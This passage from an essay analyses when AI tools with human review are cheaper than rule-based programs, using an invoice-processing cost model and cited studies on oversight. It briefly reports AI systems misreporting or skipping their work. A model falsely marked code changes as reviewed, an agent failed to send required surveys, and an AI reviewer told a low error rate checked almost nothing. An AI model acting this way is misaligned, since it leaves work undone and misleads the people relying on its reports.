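Suppose a new version of the AI tool cuts its error rate from 2% to 0.5%. If reviewers still catch 60% of errors, the cost falls to $3.02. But reviewers tend to become less vigilant as a tool becomes more reliable, and if they now catch only 30%, the cost is $4.51. The drop in vigilance cancels about a quarter of the savings. Even if reviewers caught no errors, the AI tool would cost $6.00, which is still less than the program.

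The original comparison assumed a fairly quick review. Suppose a second look also costs $1 and catches 60% of the errors that the first one missed. Together the two looks catch 84%, and the AI tool's cost falls from $9.06 to $5.28, which is less than the program's $6.80. A third look lowers it to $4.37, but a fourth costs more than it saves. So in this example the program is cheaper only when the office checks the AI tool's work too little. In practice a second look would probably help less, since the second reviewer may well miss the same errors as the first.

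Lijo models the general case using the theory of searching for lost objects, assuming that each extra minute of checking finds a fixed share of the remaining errors. A reviewer who balances checking time against losses will let errors through at the same rate whether the AI tool is wrong 10% or 5% of the time, because the reviewer spends less time checking the better tool's work. A better tool makes the work faster but no more accurate until it is good enough to use without review.

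In one of Lijo's examples, a reviewer who believes the tool's error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the time lost to missed errors is counted. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. An office that has to guess the error rate is therefore safer guessing too high.

Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, so the result may not carry over to people. The reviewer checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told it the true rate, no errors got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in its instructions, checking less saved 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes later.

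Checking an AI tool's output stops being worthwhile once errors are rare enough. In the invoice example, checking each invoice once is worthwhile only if the tool gets more than about one in 600 wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate was no higher than that, the office would need to carefully check about 1,800 invoices in a row and find no errors.

The threshold also depends on what an error would cost. Lonkar (2026) derives a similar rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field on a document. If a mistake in an invoice's description costs $50, reviewing that field saves money only when its error rate is above about 3.7%. Below that rate, a clerk could skip the descriptions and spend the time on the totals.

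Reviewers can choose what to check only if the tool helps them judge which outputs are doubtful. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of financial document work. People had to review all the output of a tool that gave no confidence ratings. When the tool cited sources and rated its confidence, they could review 49% of the output and usually keep the remaining errors within 1%, though this failed in 3 of 20 set-ups. Skipping half the reviews would save the invoice office only about 50 cents per invoice, and the office would gain more by using the time to recheck doubtful invoices.

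### Rules first, then AI

The office could also use the program for the 80% of invoices it covers and the AI tool, with review, for the rest. If the AI tool's error rate on those is still 2%, the average cost is $2.61, the lowest so far.

But the leftover invoices are the ones the rules couldn't handle, and they may be harder for the AI tool too. At an error rate of 8%, each leftover invoice would cost $33.24 to process with the tool, compared with $30 for a clerk. The combined cost would average $7.45 per invoice, so the office would do better to send the leftovers to clerks, which would lower the average to $6.80.

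An AI tool that gets 0.5% of the easy 80% of invoices wrong and 8% of the hard 20% wrong has an overall error rate of 2%, which doesn't show how much worse it does on the hard ones. The office would have to test the tool on the leftover invoices alone, where it is worth using if its error rate is below about 7.2%.

Error rates can differ greatly between tasks. In Ahuja's tests, the models made no mistakes when copying fixed fields out of documents but got about 20% of answers wrong when reconciling account balances with a list of transactions. One open model was right 93% of the time overall but 32% of the time on reconciliation. The documents for both tasks were artificial and cleaner than real ones, so Ahuja expects worse results in practice.

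### What an average cost leaves out

An average cost based on a few years of accounts can leave out rare, very large losses. Suppose one missed error in 10,000 costs $10 million, and the office handles 100,000 invoices a year. The AI tool and its reviewers miss about 800 errors a year, so they would cause such a loss about once every 12 years. Until the first such loss, the accounts would show an average cost of $9.06 per invoice, although the true average would be $17.06. The program and the clerks would miss about 280 errors a year, so including these losses raises their average from $6.80 to $9.60.

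Even the corrected averages would be a poor guide for a company that a $10 million loss would bankrupt. Lonkar recommends setting a maximum rate for critical errors and comparing only the tools that meet it on their other merits. This recommendation rests on a proof that, whatever weights go into an average score, a tool that fails completely on the critical measure can still beat one that is mediocre on everything. Testing can't show that very rare failures are rare enough, however, so for the worst losses an office needs fixed limits on what either tool can do.

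Errors can also occur in clusters. A billing program that fails only on 29 February, but on every bill that day, has an average error rate of about 0.07%, slightly lower than the invoice program's 0.1%. If it handles 320 bills a day, all 320 will be wrong on that date. The formula gives these errors the same cost as 320 errors scattered over four years. They could cost less if a clerk notices after the tenth and stops the program, or more if nobody notices and the office has to correct hundreds of bills in a week. AI errors can cluster too, for instance when the provider changes the model. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template aren't independent tests, so a trial with many similar invoices reveals less than its size suggests.

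The most practical objection is that nobody knows *L* or *d*. The loss, *L*, depends on who finds the error and how late. The share of errors that reviewers catch, *d*, can't be measured in ordinary work because nobody counts the errors they miss. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, about how they supervise coding agents. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. An office whose reviewers work this way could easily overestimate *d*. It could get a better estimate by planting known errors or having a second person recheck a sample in depth.

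Even the AI tool's measured error rate can be wrong. Ahuja found a mistake in one of the study's answer keys. The key had marked two models wrong when they were right, and a third model looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key.

But a rough estimate is often enough. The office only needs to know whether a missed error costs more or less than $565. If a missed error costs $1,000, the office needs to know whether reviewers catch more than about 71% of errors, the level at which the AI tool becomes cheaper than the program. If the plausible range is well above or well below the break-even point, the choice is clear. If the range includes that point, the office should measure before it commits.

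Combining AI with other methods can reduce the effect of its mistakes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated ways of finding mistakes in payments under SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of 100%, the number of jurisdictions that met their target fell from 21 to 17 if people reviewed only the flagged cases. If they also carried out ordinary reviews, the number fell from 27 to 25, because those reviews could find errors the AI had missed.

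### The case for replacement

Will Larson, who works at the financial company Imprint, describes a small example in *Building an internal agent*. Staff posted proposed code changes in a chat channel for colleagues to review. Larson had a language model check each change and add a symbol to the ones that no longer needed review. This usually worked, but the model sometimes marked changes that were still waiting for review, so nobody looked at them. Larson then put an ordinary script in control of the task instead.

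The script is the better choice here under both formulas. The status of a code change is recorded, so the script covers close to 100% of cases, leaving almost none for people to handle. Human review couldn't compensate for the AI version's errors, because the symbol was meant to save people from having to look.

Salesforce's customers had similar problems. *What the "Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs" crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* reports that the home-security company Vivint found its AI agent was not sending customer surveys despite clear instructions. Other customers found that models began to skip steps when given more than eight instructions. Sending a survey after every service call takes one line of code. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a Salesforce marketing executive, as saying "we all had more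 confidence in LLMs a year ago". Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* reports that the company called the resulting story of lost trust an oversimplification.

The formulas understate one advantage of replacement because they treat *q* as constant. As long as the invoices don't change, *q* should fall as engineers repair the program's faults.

The formulas also leave out the cost of writing the program. If that were $50,000, a saving of $2.26 per invoice would repay it after about 22,000 invoices. This objection is weaker now that language models can write programs. Larson says an AI coding tool can almost always turn the written instructions into a working script on the first attempt.

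Larson doesn't want to replace every use of a language model with code. Imprint still starts each new task with a model, and writes code for the task only if the model proves too unreliable or slow. That code can also call a model for a step that needs one.

### The case for keeping the AI tool

For much office work, no deterministic program exists, so the only alternative to AI is to do the work by hand. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the case for using AI on such work in *Management as AI superpower*, an essay on the website One Useful Thing. He compares the time a person would need to do a task with the time needed to instruct the AI and check its work, allowing for the chance that the result is unusable.

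Mollick's example uses *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI test of professional tasks that take experts about seven hours. Checking an AI's attempt takes about an hour, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts 72% of the time. Mollick estimates that people would save an average of three hours per task if they tried the AI first and did the task themselves whenever it failed. His figures actually give a saving of about four hours, not counting time spent writing instructions. An AI tool that fails without warning more than a quarter of the time would therefore still be well worth having.

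That calculation assumes the expert recognises every bad result, so *d* is 100% and missed errors add no cost. In the invoice example, missed errors made up nearly all of the AI tool's cost. *GDPval* acknowledges that its analysis leaves out catastrophic mistakes. The saving is therefore most believable where bad work is easy to spot or cheap to correct. Birgitta Böckeler of the software consultancy Thoughtworks reached a similar view of early coding assistants in *How to tackle unreliability of coding assistants* (2023). She found them useful when she could test a suggestion quickly and had room for error.

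In *The Best Available Human Standard*, Mollick argues that people should compare AI with the best person available to help, not with an ideal expert. If the office has no clerk to handle the invoices its program rejects, the relevant cost is that of leaving them unpaid, rather than $30 for manual work. Mollick wrote this when GPT-4 was current, and he did not think AI was yet safe enough for medicine, education or mental health care, where the shortage of experts is most serious.

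In *I still care about the code* (2025), Böckeler also suggests that restricting a language model enough to make it predictable might remove what made it valuable. She weighs the impact of a mistake (*L*), its probability (*p*) and the chance of catching it (*d*), and still reads the code when the impact is high and mistakes are hard to catch.

The case for keeping an AI tool is much weaker once people stop reviewing its work. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. Even the invoice tool, with its 2% error rate, would cost $20 per invoice without review, almost three times as much as the program.
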